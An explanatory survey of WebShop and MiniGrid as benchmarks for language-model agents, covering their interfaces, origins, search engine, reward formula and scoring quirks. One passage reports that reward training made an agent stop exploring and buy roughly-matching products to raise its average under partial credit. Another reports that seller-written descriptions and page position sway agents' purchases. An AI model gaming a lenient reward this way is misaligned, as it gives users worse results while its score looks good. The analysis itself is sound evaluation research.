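# WebShop and MiniGrid as tests of language-model agents

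## What the two environments are and why language models are tested in them

WebShop is a simulated online store, and MiniGrid is a family of small two-dimensional grid worlds. Researchers built both to train learning programs and now also use them to test language-model agents. A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads a description of its situation, writes an action, and reads the result.

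*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shopper who wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent has to search a catalogue of more than a million products, open the likely ones, choose the colour and press the buy button. The store then returns a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the purchase fits the request.

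MiniGrid's tasks look more like a board game. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, now maintains MiniGrid, and in its *Door Key* the instruction is to "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The grid contains a key, a locked door and a green goal square, and the agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells. Reaching the square earns a reward that shrinks with every step taken, and running out of time earns 0.

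### The loop

An episode is one attempt at a task. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent replies with an action, and the environment updates in response. The episode ends when the agent buys something in WebShop or reaches its goal in MiniGrid, or when it hits the step limit.

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows the whole loop between agent and environment in about a dozen lines of Python. One call sets up the world. Then the function `policy` turns each observation into an action, and `step` carries out the action and returns a new observation, a reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over. The user supplies `policy`, which can be a small neural network, a list of hand-written rules or a large language model. WebShop has the same kind of interface, which is a large part of why researchers could so easily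 use language models in environments that predate them.

A language model acts in either environment through surrounding code, known as the harness, which writes each observation out as text, lists the permitted actions and turns the model's reply back into a move. In *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a collection of six games for testing language models, the harness responds to an illegal move by returning an error message to the model, carrying out a default action and logging the error. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the option of writing a thought, which can be any text, in place of an action, and later test suites adopted it. A thought changes nothing in the store or the grid and brings back no observation, but it stays in the text that the model reads at the next step.

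WebShop gives a reward only when the agent makes a purchase, and MiniGrid by default gives one only when the agent completes its mission, so the reward doesn't show which of the earlier steps helped.

### Prompting a model and training it on rewards

A prompted model acts on instructions, sometimes with a worked example or two, and its weights stay fixed. Testers record the reward but don't use it to train the model. In 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues put one or two examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model, and its success rate on WebShop was 10 percentage points higher than that of agents trained on a thousand or more task instances.

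Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights by training it on rewards. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score called an "advantage".

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. Suppose four attempts at the sneaker task earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes every action in the first attempt more probable and every action in the last one less probable, including any sensible search with which the last attempt happened to begin.

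Wang and colleagues try to fix that unfairness by using the fact that different attempts at one shopping task often land on the same page. They estimate a page's value from the average outcome of all the attempts that passed through it, and credit a click with the rise in value from one page to the next. This raised success on WebShop by up to 14.4% over the plain method. The problem hardly arises in the older kind of reward training, where a model writes one answer and people or a program grade it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats that case as a decision process with a single step.

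A model can also learn by imitation, training on recordings of good episodes. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports WebShop results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters at each stage of training. The model succeeded in 0.5% of tasks when only prompted, 66.5% after imitating 6,130 recorded trajectories from eleven environments, and 76.5% after also learning from its own high-reward attempts. GPT-4-Turbo, only prompted, succeeded in 15.5%. The smaller model had practised in WebShop and GPT-4-Turbo had not, so its higher score does not show that it was the more capable of the two. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports a similar figure, 75.2%, for a model trained on rewards. Such results are good evidence that a training method works in WebShop, but much weaker evidence of what a model can do in a store it has never visited.

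### What the agent cannot see

The WebShop and MiniGrid papers describe the two environments as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets an observation instead of the state itself, and the observation may leave out things that matter to its choice.

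| Element | Meaning | WebShop | MiniGrid (Door Key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, states | the ways the world can be | the page now open | where the agent, key, door and goal are, and whether the door is locked |
| A, actions | what the agent can do | search for a phrase, click a button | turn, move forward, pick up, open |
| O, observations | what the agent receives | the text of the page and the request | the cells in view, the direction it faces, the mission |
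| T, transitions | how an action changes the state | each button leads to a fixed page | moving forward shifts the agent one cell, if nothing blocks it |
| R, reward | the number the environment pays | 0 to 1, at the purchase | 0 until the goal, then 1 minus a charge for steps |

The last item in the list is an observation function, which determines the observation each state produces. Yao, Chen and colleagues add a set of instructions to their version, and Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues add a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

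In general, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. WebShop is deterministic, as is MiniGrid by default, and T is then a function from S × A to S. WebShop's search engine, for example, returns the same results for the same query. MiniGrid users can add random slips. Without them, if an agent attempts the same task twice from the same start and gets different results, the difference came from the agent.

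It also simplifies what a good agent has to work out. An agent with a partial view needs a belief state b, an estimate of how likely each possible state is, given everything it has seen and done. After an action a and an observation o, the rule for updating it is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

In a world without chance, this only requires ruling out possibilities. If the key is equally likely to be in any of twenty unseen cells, and the agent turns and sees that eight of them are empty, each of the other twelve now has a 1/12 probability of containing the key.

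The description fits MiniGrid better than it fits WebShop. A state in WebShop is a web page, which the agent can read. The agent cannot see the rest of the catalogue or the labels, such as "waterproof", that the store attaches to each product and checks when it computes the reward. In MiniGrid, the missing information is spatial, and an experimenter can choose to reveal it. *Minari* (2026), a library of recorded episodes for reinforcement learning, includes every level of BabyAI, a MiniGrid offshoot, in two versions, one with the usual partial view and one with the whole grid.

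A language model has no built-in belief state, so what it knows about earlier steps depends on how much of the transcript the harness passes to it. Paglieri and colleagues keep the last 16 observations. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a newer suite of 37 grid tasks, supplies two standard harnesses that pass on only the current observation. With either of these, an agent that sees a key and then turns away has no record that the key exists. If it then wanders about, its behaviour reflects the harness much more than the model.

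### Where they came from

Four computer scientists at Princeton built WebShop, a simulated online store. They thought that existing environments for language-using agents either contained too little real language or were hard to enlarge because people had to supply the feedback. To solve both problems, they scraped 1.18 million products from Amazon, paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping requests, and used a matching rule to compute the reward. The agents in their paper learned by imitation and reinforcement learning, starting from more than 1,600 human demonstrations. They hoped that work of this kind would lead to practical web agents, and they offered WebShop as a testbed for that research.

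MiniGrid comes from Mila, the Québec AI institute in Montreal, and was in use by 2018. In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how many examples a program needs to learn to follow instructions, because a human teacher can supply only a limited number. They found the available grid worlds unsuited to instructions with several parts, so they wrote MiniGrid. They kept it simple so that it would run fast, since measuring how many examples are needed means repeating the training many times. It could run at more than 3,000 frames a second on a laptop. On top of it they built BabyAI, 19 levels with instructions in a small artificial subset of English, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". That subset allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. In their experiments, the learning methods of the day needed far too much data.

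The MiniGrid paper appeared in 2023, when the library was already popular. According to the paper, the library was meant mainly for graduate students, and the first priority was to make it easy to understand and modify. The Farama Foundation has since added the BabyAI levels to the library.

Berseth still counts MiniGrid as a benchmark designed primarily for reinforcement-learning agents. Neither the MiniGrid project nor the WebShop project involved certifying a finished language model as fit for use.

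### How they became tests for language models

By 2023 the standard tests for language models were sets of questions. A school mathematics problem gives the model all the information it needs and asks for one answer, so it is a poor test of whether the model can look for missing information or recover from a mistake. Testing those abilities required environments with many steps and automatic scoring, and reinforcement learning researchers had already built many of them.

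In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 29 language models in eight environments, including WebShop. Researchers had previously used WebShop mainly to evaluate agents trained for it, but this team proposed evaluating models with "mere prompting" and set 200 shopping tasks. From the results across all eight environments, they concluded that even GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was not yet a practically usable agent.

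BabyAI took more work to adapt for language models because its observations were arrays of numbers. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a version that describes the view in words, to train a language model on the game's rewards. Paglieri and colleagues reused that version in BALROG, where BabyAI is the easiest of six games. A person can finish a BabyAI task in seconds, with about ten moves, but needs years to master NetHack, the hardest game. BALROG generates a new episode each time, so a model is unlikely to be tested on one it has memorised.

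WebShop and BabyAI first appear side by side in *AgentBoard*, a suite of nine tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose tasks that take several rounds and hide part of the situation because, they argued, practical work does both. They gave BabyAI text observations and text actions, and gave WebShop clearer error messages. They also added a measure of partial progress to both, because so many models failed outright that success rates could not distinguish them. In Stanford AIMS Lab's item-by-item record of the results, also titled *AgentBoard*, 13 models of that period had a solve rate of 19% for "pick up the blue key" and zero for buying a French vanilla soy candle under 50 dollars. AgentGym later included both among its fourteen environments, with 200 test tasks for WebShop and 90 for BabyAI, and offered them for training as well as testing.

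*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) still uses the two environments together and describes a different difficulty in each. In BabyAI, the agent must follow unfamiliar instructions made up of familiar words, while in WebShop it must find information amid noise and limit how much it searches.

Scores have risen a great deal since GPT-4 was first tested, but a high average is not enough to show that an agent is reliable. Reliability also depends on how consistently the agent performs over repeated runs, how well it handles changed conditions, how serious its errors are, and whether it signals doubt honestly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which borrows its standards from safety-critical engineering, argues that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability. If so, an agent could get the top score in both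 environments and still be a poor choice for making purchases unsupervised. It is therefore an open question what a good score in either environment shows about an agent's reliability.

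## Searching, comparing and buying in WebShop

The value of a good WebShop score depends on what an agent has to do to get it. The store resembles a small copy of Amazon, but shopping there is simpler in some ways and more demanding in others.

### The catalogue and the pages

The store's 1.18 million products come from five parts of Amazon: beauty, food, fashion, furniture and electronics. Every product has a title, a price and some descriptive text, and many have options, such as size or colour, that a buyer selects on the product page. The hidden labels, called attributes, are phrases such as "dry skin". Each product has about three, drawn from a pool of 670. To make the pool, a program extracted likely two-word phrases from the product texts, and the WebShop team removed those that described nothing, such as "oz ml".

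Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote the requests, which average 16 words. Each worker saw one product, with its attributes and options, and wrote an instruction that would lead a clever assistant to it. Every request therefore has a target product, though the agent never learns which one. Because the full catalogue always contains at least one product that fits, the agent never has to tell the customer that the shop has nothing suitable.

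Yao and colleagues distribute WebShop with only 1,000 products loaded so that it starts quickly, and a user has to edit a settings file to load the rest. A search returns at most 50 products, which is 5% of the small catalogue and about 0.004% of the full one. A tester who keeps the default therefore runs a much easier search task that is still called WebShop.

An agent moves among four kinds of page.

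| Page | What the agent reads | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Search | the request | type a query |
| Results | up to ten products | open a product, turn the page, return to the search bar |
| Item | one product's title, price and options | select an option, open the details, go back, buy |
| Item detail | the product's description or list of features | go back to the item page |

The agent writes its own search phrases and does everything else by clicking buttons. There is no basket, address form or payment step. The agent can receive each page as HTML or in a "simple" form without the extra markup.

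Early language-model agents had trouble even with this small set of buttons. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 in the ReAct format of thoughts and actions for *LASER*, a Tencent project separate from AgentBoard. After rejecting a product, the model often tried to turn to the next page of results while still on the product's page, which has no button for that. In other episodes it kept turning pages until it ran out of steps. Their own agent, also called LASER, gives the model only the actions that work on the current page, and it never made an invalid move. The harness can therefore handle navigation, leaving the model to deal with the language.

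### A search engine that matches words

WebShop ranks products with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It scores a product d against a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word w:

score(q, d) = Σ_w IDF(w) · f(w, d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/L)]

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the product's text, |d| is the length of that text, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants. IDF(w) measures how rare the word is and is roughly the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of products and n is the number that contain the word. If one word occurs in 100,000 of the 1.18 million products and another in only 100, their weights are about 2.5 and 9.4, so a match on the rarer word counts nearly four times as much. Each repetition of a word raises a product's score by less than the one before, and matches in longer texts count for less.

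The formula doesn't account for meaning. If a seller writes 66"w, the query words "inches" and "width" add nothing to that product's score but raise the scores of products whose sellers spelled those words out.

The engine returns the 50 highest-scoring products on five pages of ten. When the WebShop team used each request, word for word, as the query, the target product appeared on the first page about a third of the time and was missing from the 50 results more than half the time. The target was therefore on pages two to five for at most about one request in six. If an agent wants to find the target itself and finds nothing suitable on the first page, it usually does better to change the query than to keep turning pages.

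### Buying a blackout shade

One of the test requests is for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. A human shopper took eight actions:

1. Search for "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades".
2. Open a product by Calyx.
3. Return to the search bar.
4. Search for "66 x 66 blackout shades".
5. Open a product by Milin.
6. Select the size, 66"w x 66"h.
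7. Select the variant "cordless bottom up-blackout-white".
8. Buy.

The purchase earned the full reward of 1. Most of the skill is in step 4. The new query leaves out "inches", "width" and "height", which product texts often abbreviate, and adds "blackout", which the shopper had left out the first time. It also drops "white", which does no harm here because the shopper selects white from the variants on the product page.

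The team's best-scoring agent in 2022, which had learned from human demonstrations and then from rewards, took three actions. It searched for "white blackout shades 65 inches in width and 66 inches in height", opened one product page for a window shade, and bought the shade without selecting a size or colour. The width in its query was wrong by an inch, and it received a reward of 0.2 for the purchase.

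### What a shopper has to get right

Writing the search query is the only part of the task in which the agent has to choose its own words. The team advised its human shoppers to "hack the search engine a little bit". For a lightweight, rubber-soled hiking shoe in vinyl acetate, size 9.5, it told them not to paste in the whole request but to try "rubber soled hiking shoe vinyl acetate", then, if the results were poor, "hiking shoe lightweight vinyl acetate", and finally "lightweight climbing shoe vinyl". The 2022 agent could not revise its queries in response to results, because its search component, trained on 1,421 pairs of requests and human queries, took only the request as input. A language-model agent that keeps its transcript can at least see which queries have already failed.

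The agent then has to judge whether a product fits the request, and only the text counts. In an example from the advice to human shoppers, the request is for blue ankle socks in size 11. A product whose photograph seems to show blue ankle socks is not a match if its title, description, features and options never mention those things. Consistent with this, removing the 2022 agent's image input lowered its success rate only from 29.0% to 28.4%. Attributes are hidden, so an agent that wants something "easy to install" has to look for evidence of it in the seller's text. Yao and colleagues include a setting that adds an attributes tab to the product page, which would make this judgement much easier.

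After finding the right product, the agent must also click the right options, even if the product's title already includes the size or colour. The 2022 agents fell furthest behind people in choosing options. On the part of the reward that covers options, human experts averaged 73.9 out of 100 and the agent trained only on demonstrations averaged 45.2. The gap on attributes was much smaller, 81.8 against 69.3. Sellers' names for options can be cryptic, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". The team warns that an agent may use such an unusual name as a clue to the product and ignore the rest of the request.

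People also buy without comparing products. One shopper looking for a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish for under 190 dollars ran a single search, opened a lamp, clicked an option and bought it, earning a reward of 0.33. The WebShop paper attributes failures like this to impatience.

Sometimes the best match is a product the shopper has already viewed and left. Asked to buy a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 inches square, in a colour called "gingko light", a human opened one product, read its details, looked at several others, and then went back to the first and bought it. This took 17 actions and earned the full reward, while the 2022 agent bought a different cover after three actions and earned 0.25. To go back, a shopper must remember where the earlier product was and how well it matched. The agent chose its clicks using only the current page. A version that also saw the previous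 page and its last five actions scored slightly lower on average, 57.3 compared with 59.9.

LASER keeps a list of the products it has examined and rejected, and if it runs out of steps, it buys one of them. Ma and colleagues found that this raised its success rate from 48.4% to 50.0% and its average reward, on a scale of 100, from 71.2 to 75.6. Part of the gain has little to do with memory, since an episode that ends without a purchase earns no reward and almost any purchase earns some. But a few of these last-minute purchases fully met the request, which means the agent had already examined a matching product and rejected it.

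### The choice oracle

To find out whether searching or choosing was holding agents back, the WebShop team built a program called a choice oracle, which takes over after a query is entered. The oracle has access to the reward rule and the hidden attributes. It opens every result, tries every combination of options, and buys whatever earns the highest reward, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps per request. The team ran it on 500 test requests, with queries from different sources.

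| Source of the query | Success when the shopper chooses | Success when the oracle chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The request, word for word | 9.6% | 85.4% |
| The 2022 agent trained on demonstrations | 29.1% | 84.2% |
| Human experts' first query | – | 85.6% |
| Human experts' last query | 59.6% | 87.8% |

A fixed rule that pastes the request into the search box, opens the first result and buys it without selecting any options succeeded 9.6% of the time. With the same queries, the oracle succeeded nearly nine times as often. Its success rate varied by only 3.6 percentage points between the best and worst sources of queries, so most of the difficulty lay in what happened after the search.

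Experiments on the 2022 agent support the same conclusion. Searching with the plain request instead of its learned queries lowered its success rate by about 3 percentage points. Replacing the pretrained language model that chose its clicks with one trained from scratch on the same demonstrations cut its success rate by nearly two-thirds.

The oracle makes searching look easier than it is for anyone else. It can succeed with a poor ranking because it checks all 50 results, whereas an agent that opens one or two products needs a good one near the top. "Choosing" also covers several abilities: reading a product page correctly, selecting options, and looking at more than one product. The oracle also has knowledge that no shopper has, so an agent would not reach 85.4% merely by reading more carefully. The team considered the opposite experiment, an oracle for searching, but the number of possible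 queries is unlimited. One simple version would search for the target's name, but that nearly always puts the target at the top of the list and leaves the agent nothing to choose.

The results for human experts are harder to interpret. In at least 28% of requests, the results of the expert's last search included a purchase worth the full reward that the expert did not make. Some of these misses must be due to carelessness, and others come from the strict reward rule, which can reject a purchase that a person would accept.

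A second version of the WebShop paper gives much lower figures for the oracle, 52.6% with the plain request and 61.0% with the experts' last query. It describes an oracle that tries all available options, while the oracle in the other version tries all combinations of them. That may explain the gap, since products like the blackout shade need two selections at once. By the lower figures, the experts did almost as well as the oracle, at 59.6%, and the team concluded that people were already good at choosing. The conclusion about the agents holds in both versions, because even the weaker oracle raises the result for the plain request from 9.6% to 52.6%. The two versions differ on how much the human experts could still improve.

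### How far shoppers look

The team also counted how many pages each kind of shopper visited. The table gives averages, with the longest episode in brackets.

| Shopper | Pages visited | Products opened | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 3.0 (3) | 1.0 (1) | 1.0 (1) |
| Agent trained on demonstrations | 9.4 (90) | 1.6 (11) | 1.3 (17) |
| The same agent after training on rewards | 4.5 (5) | 1.0 (1) | 1.0 (1) |
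| Human experts | 11.3 (114) | 1.9 (16) | 1.4 (16) |

After training on rewards, the agent stopped exploring. It searched once, opened one product and bought it, which roughly halved the length of its path. Its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7% and its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. WebShop gives partial reward for a near miss, so an agent can raise its average by buying something roughly right without looking further. The blackout shade episode is an example of this behavior.

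The human experts explored only a little more. They made only one search in about three-quarters of their episodes, and the average of 1.9 products includes some very long episodes, such as one that ran to 114 pages. A year later, the GPT-4 agent LASER behaved in much the same way. Ma and colleagues report that its most common episode had three steps (search, select, buy), and that its results generally got worse as episodes got longer.

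### Finding a suitable product and finding the best one

Such short episodes can succeed because a WebShop request is a list of conditions, and any purchase that meets all of them earns the full reward. Write A for the set of products that meet the conditions. The agent's task is to find any member of A, which is a problem of constraint satisfaction. A customer usually wants more than that, namely the member of A that he or she would like best:

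x* = argmax u(x), over all x in A

where u(x) stands for how much the customer would value product x. WebShop has no u. If the customer asks for black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars, a pair at 89 dollars and an equally suitable pair at 45 earn the same reward.

The set A often has several members. When the plain request was used as the query, the target was among the 50 results less than half the time, but the stronger oracle earned the full reward on 85.4% of requests. It must therefore have earned the full reward with a product other than the target on more than a third of requests. This makes WebShop easier than finding one particular item among a million.

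It also affects when an agent can stop. The agent can check whether a shade measures 66 by 66 inches on that shade's own page, and once it has found a match, it gains nothing by searching further. Whether a shade is the cheapest depends on the prices of all the others. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which compares ways of connecting agents to online shops, calls this a global constraint because the agent must first identify all the relevant products and then pick the one with the lowest price.

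*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks of that kind in four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers between them. A typical task is to find the cheapest offer for a particular phone. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, completed every task that involved adding a named product to the basket or checking out, as long as it could read the page's structure as text. On the cheapest-product tasks, its best result was 63%, with a notepad for products it had already seen, compared with 54% without one. On tasks that asked for all the offers matching an exact description, its best result was 69%, which fell to 65% with the notepad.

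This fits the idea that comparing products requires memory in a way that plain searching doesn't. But there were only 26 cheapest-product tasks and 23 of the other kind, so each of these differences amounts to about one to three tasks. The firmer result is that a model that never failed at the checkout still failed more than a third of the time when it had to compare prices.

*AgenticShop* (2026), a test of personalised shopping, separates customers who want a specific item from those who know only the category, such as earbuds, and those who are just exploring. A good agent offers someone who knows only the category several alternatives that suit their tastes and lets them compare. WebShop's requests are closer to those of customers who want a specific item, and every episode ends in one purchase, made without consulting the customer.

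WebShop's pages also lack much of what people use to decide between suitable products. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, a follow-up project, asked 75 people to complete a shopping task in WebShop and say what was missing. They mentioned customer ratings and reviews 53 times, similar products 41 times and frequently asked questions 37 times.

Following conditions and choosing well are separate abilities. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. When the instruction specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested made almost no mistakes. The same models did worse when the instruction didn't say what to look for and one product was better than the others but otherwise identical. When the better product's rating was one-tenth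 of a star higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different product 28.7% of the time. When the cheapest product was only slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the error rates had been falling with each release.

A product's position on the page also affected whether language models chose it. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products at random and fitted a statistical model in which the probability of choosing a product is proportional to exp(U), where U adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and other features. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to U, so Claude was about 3.4 (e^1.224) times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. Telling the language models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

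*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gives agents several product pages open in tabs and asks them to add "the best product" to the basket, without defining "best". Varying the prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages caused large and predictable shifts in what the agents chose.

WebShop cannot detect any of this, because an agent gets the full reward for any suitable product, even if it always takes the first one on the list. As *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) points out, WebShop measures whether an agent completes the task, but not how seller-controlled content changes the agent's preferences. The effect can be worth money to sellers. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopper. WebShop would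 give a reward of 1 in every case if the rewritten product and its rivals all met the customer's conditions.

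## How WebShop scores a purchase

When the agent presses the buy button, WebShop counts how many of the customer's conditions the purchase meets, divides by the number of conditions, and lowers the result if the product seems to be the wrong kind of thing. Yao and colleagues write the rule as

r = r_type · (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U stands for what the customer wants and Y for what the agent bought. The first term in the numerator is the number of wanted attributes among the product's hidden labels, and the second is the number of wanted options the agent selected. The third is 1 if the price is within the customer's limit and 0 if it isn't. The denominator is the number of attributes wanted plus the number of options wanted, plus 1 for the price. The type factor, r_type, is 1 for a product of the right kind and can fall to 0 for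 other products.

The sneaker request asks for shoes that are good in the rain and puffy, which correspond to the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole". It also specifies one option, the colour black and blue, and a price limit of 90 dollars. Each of these four conditions is worth a quarter of the score.

| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
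| Suitable shoes in black and blue, 85 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | met | 1 | 1 |
| The same shoes, no colour selected | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | met | 1 | 0.75 |
| Suitable shoes in black and blue, 95 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | missed | 1 | 0.75 |
| A product of doubtful type, no colour selected | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | met | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Cheap sneakers with neither attribute, no colour selected | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | met | 1 | 0.25 |

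An agent that finds the right shoe but doesn't click the colour earns 3/4, and an agent that buys any sneakers under 90 dollars earns at least 1/4. All conditions count equally, so waterproofing matters no more than the right colour. Each condition counts for more when the request has fewer of them. If the customer had asked for only one attribute, the reward for the right shoe without the colour selected would have dropped to 2/3.

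The price limit is always above the target product's price, but it can change between runs. *ExpeL* (2023), a paper on agents that learn from their own past attempts, reports that the original release draws product prices and price limits at random from a range. *ExpeL* replaced these random values with averages so that every run would pose the same tasks.

### The type factor

Yao and colleagues use butter and plant-based meat to explain why the rule needs a type factor. Both might be cruelty-free and non-GMO and come in packs of two, so without the factor, a shopper told to buy butter could buy plant-based meat and earn the full reward.

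To calculate the factor, the program measures the overlap between the nouns and proper nouns in the purchased product's title and those in the target's title. It also compares the two products' categories. In all the published formulas, the factor is 0 when there is no overlap and 0.1 when the overlap is above 0 but below 0.1. The formulas differ on when the factor is 0.5. Liu and colleagues give the same condition as *ExpeL*, the appendix of the WebShop paper gives another, and *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) gives a third, which ignores categories.

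| Version | The factor is 0.5 when | Factor for buying the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop paper, appendix | overlap is above 0.2 and both the broad and the fine category match | 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues; *ExpeL* | overlap is at most 0.2 and neither the query nor the category matches | 1 |
| *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory* | overlap is at most 0.2 | 1 |

The store cannot be using the appendix version of the rule. That version would halve the reward for buying the target, and it would give the full factor to a product that has an overlap of 0.15 and comes from another category. The paper also reports an average type score of 100 out of 100 in a sample of 100 episodes by expert shoppers, which could hardly happen if close matches scored 0.5. The inequality is probably a misprint.

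*ShopSimulator* (2026), a newer shopping test that follows WebShop's implementation, supports the version in the second row. It lists three criteria, any one of which is enough to avoid the factor of 0.5: the two products have the same initial search query, their category paths share at least two steps, or their titles overlap by more than 0.2. The "query" is probably the sub-category name, such as "Pendants and Chandeliers", that the WebShop team used to collect the product from Amazon.

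The overlap is the share of nouns in the target's title that also appear in the purchased product's title. If the target's title has twelve nouns, one shared noun gives an overlap of 0.08 and a factor of 0.1, even if the two products are in the same category. Two shared nouns give an overlap of 0.17 and a factor of 1 if the query or category matches, or 0.5 if neither does. Three give an overlap of 0.25 and a factor of 1, regardless of category. A suitable product can therefore lose nine-tenths of its reward because its seller and the target's seller used different words in their titles.

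Something like this seems to have happened to a human shopper who had to buy a "lead free bracelet birthday cake jar candle" for under 50 dollars. The shopper bought an eight-ounce tin of a product called "Happy Birthday Candle" and received a reward of 0.03. Meeting one of three conditions, with a factor of 0.1, gives 0.033. With a factor of 0.5, meeting one condition would give a reward that low only if the request had about sixteen conditions. So the program apparently scored the birthday candle as almost entirely the wrong kind of product, even though the request was for a birthday candle.

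### Task score and success rate

Two numbers summarise an agent's rewards over N test episodes:

task score = 100 · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

success rate = (number of episodes with r = 1) / N

Suppose one agent makes a perfect purchase on 75% of its tasks and scores zero on the rest, while another misses one of four conditions on every task. Both have a task score of 75, but the first has a success rate of 75% and the second has a success rate of zero.

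A full success adds the same amount to both measures, so any gap between them comes from the failures. The average reward of a failed episode is

(task score / 100 − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

Applied to the 2022 results, this gives the last column below.

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Average reward when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent trained on demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
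| The same agent after training on rewards | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

The fixed rule buys the first search result without selecting an option, so it can earn the full reward only on requests that don't require one. Its failed purchases still earn 0.40 on average and account for most of its task score. Training the agent on rewards raised its task score without producing more successes, because its failed purchases matched the requests slightly better.

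For this reason, a task score alone is a poor measure of how often an agent gets an order right. Recent papers usually give both numbers. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) calculates them with the reward function "exactly as released" by the WebShop server. *T²PO* (2026), which presents a method of training agents on rewards, adds separate scores for title, type, attributes and options, which help locate an agent's mistakes. But it defines task score as 10 times the average reward instead of 100, so its 7.5 equals the usual 75.

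### Where the conditions come from

The rule can check only what someone has labelled. The WebShop team picked the attributes by hand from the 200 highest-ranked phrases in each product category. The team acknowledges that this could introduce bias, since a labeller may know more about sports gear than about makeup.

The resulting labels vary widely in how specific they are. The team's instructions to request writers show a spatula for hair-removal cream with labels that include "easy apply", "high quality" and "beauty salon". Nearly every seller claims high quality, so a shopper comparing two sellers' descriptions has little chance of telling which spatula has that label. Yao and colleagues mention "easy to use" as another label that is too generic.

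Labels are also sparse. The average product has 263 words of text but only about three labels, so many of its attributes are unlabeled. Under exact matching, a waterproof shoe without the label "waterproof" fails the requirement that it be waterproof.

The people who wrote the requests earned 15 cents for each one. They ticked the labels and options they meant to include and then wrote a sentence. The scoring rule uses the list of conditions, not the sentence. If a writer ticked "soft sole" but worded the sentence so loosely that nobody could guess the label, a shopper who buys a product without that label still gets a lower score. Ignoring a wish that has no label doesn't lower the score unless the wish affects the type factor.

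Options, by contrast, can be too specific. The search engine also indexes option names, so a seller's unusual name for a variant can lead an agent straight to the target. The scoring rule gives no credit for anything shown only in a photograph.

### Checking the rule against human judgement

The WebShop team tested the scoring rule on 200 episodes, 100 by average crowd workers and 100 by the best ones. Reviewers scored each purchase by hand without seeing the automatic score. They used the same formula but accepted synonyms and similar wording. For example, they gave credit when the request was for something "lightweight" and the product's description said "easy carry", but not when the shopper picked blue although the requested cyan was available.

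For the average workers, the automatic score was 74.9 and the manual score was 76.3, with a correlation of 0.856. Of the automatic scores, 87% were within 10% of the manual ones. For the experts, the automatic score was 81.5 and the manual score was 89.9, with a correlation of 0.773. The automatic score was never higher than the manual one. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reward is a reasonably close lower bound on actual performance.

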